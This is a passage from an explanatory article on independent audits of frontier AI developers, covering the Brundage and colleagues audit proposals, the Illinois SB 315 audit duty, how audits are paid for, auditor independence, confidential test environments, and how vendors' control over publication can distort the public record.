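All four levels concern safety and security. The auditors would look at misuse, harmful errors, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. Harmful errors include damage to a user's property by an unreliable system, so an audit could cover an agent that corrupts a firm's accounts, but not a model that writes duller essays than its predecessor.

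An audit can also go out of date quickly. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort on 4 March 2026, so a three-week review finished the day before would have been out of date within a day. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse when their assumptions no longer hold. They propose yearly or half-yearly reviews of a company's management, extra reviews after new releases or serious incidents, and continuous automatic monitoring of fast-changing parts such as the API. But monitoring only the API would have missed that spring's faults in Claude Code.

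### The audit duty in Illinois

Illinois has passed the first law in the United States to require third-party audits of large AI developers. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the audit requirement applies to companies that develop the most advanced models and earned more than $500 million in the previous year.

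Such a company must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its systems and manages its internal use of its models. The law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor reports that the company must also hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, to check its compliance with the framework requirements. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, written before the governor signed the bill, adds that the auditor must judge whether the company's internal controls work and look for material gaps.

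The Act does not cover the ordinary quality of a model, before or after release. Companies must publish a report before deploying a new or substantially modified model, and must report critical safety incidents, but the required assessments concern catastrophic risk. If an update reorganises the billing developer's files, an auditor could still correctly find that the vendor had followed its framework. The developer could not sue under the Act, because only the state's attorney general can enforce it. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft.

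Other governments may follow. DLA Piper (2026) reports that a draft federal bill, the "Great American AI Act", would have the government license and supervise the auditors that large developers would hire. Virginia has passed a law requiring officials to study a similar system.

### Payment, confidentiality and publication

Serious audits need more staff time than volunteers can give and more access than a public API allows. Brundage and colleagues argue that with a private auditing industry, both commercial and non-profit, the public would not have to rely on the companies' own tests or on governments that may lack the expertise and speed. An auditor under contract can interview staff and read confidential records, and can be held liable for leaking them.

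The Decoder reports that business customers and insurers could create demand for audits even where no law requires them. For example, an insurer might ask for an audit before pricing a firm's cover against damage by AI agents. The cost would be modest for a large vendor, since a level 1 audit at the upper estimate of $600,000 is 0.12 percent of $500 million, the revenue at which the Illinois duty begins.

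One vendor's fee can be a large part of an auditor's income, for example $1 million of the $3 million it earns in a year. After a critical report, the vendor could switch to a more lenient auditor. According to Carahsoft's summary, the Illinois law bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developer, but the developer still hires them.

To limit this pressure, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, use standard contracts and earn their income from several sources. People would have to wait before moving between a vendor and an auditor. At level 3 and above, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. AVERI accepts free API use from the leading developers but no cash, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). Many of the paper's contributors also work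 for organisations that test models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and these organisations could gain from more demand for audits.

Confidentiality can improve a test, though it can also make the test less transparent. In a secure test environment, the auditor does not see the vendor's trade secrets, and the vendor cannot train a model on the auditor's questions because it does not see them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such a system, but only with small models that were not in public use.

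A reader of the published report sees less than the auditor did. The Illinois law requires the company to publish a summary and a redacted report, within 30 days according to Carahsoft. A redaction could remove the settings a customer needs to judge whether the result applies to her. Brundage and colleagues write that when voluntary tests use confidential information, vendors often have considerable influence over the timing, the scope and what the evaluator may publish, under contracts that outsiders rarely see.

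This influence can distort the public record even if every published report is accurate. Suppose evaluators carry out ten assessments, five favourable and five unfavourable, and vendors block four of the unfavourable ones. The public then sees six reports, five of them favourable, and may conclude that 83 percent of the systems did well when only half did. To prevent this, an evaluator needs to secure publication rights before it knows the results.

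Brundage and colleagues would let vendors correct factual errors in an audit report before publication, which is fair. They also expect that, before the report comes out, companies will sometimes fix the problems an auditor finds. These fixes are good for future customers, but a report that describes only the repaired system would not help a user understand why her work went badly the month before.
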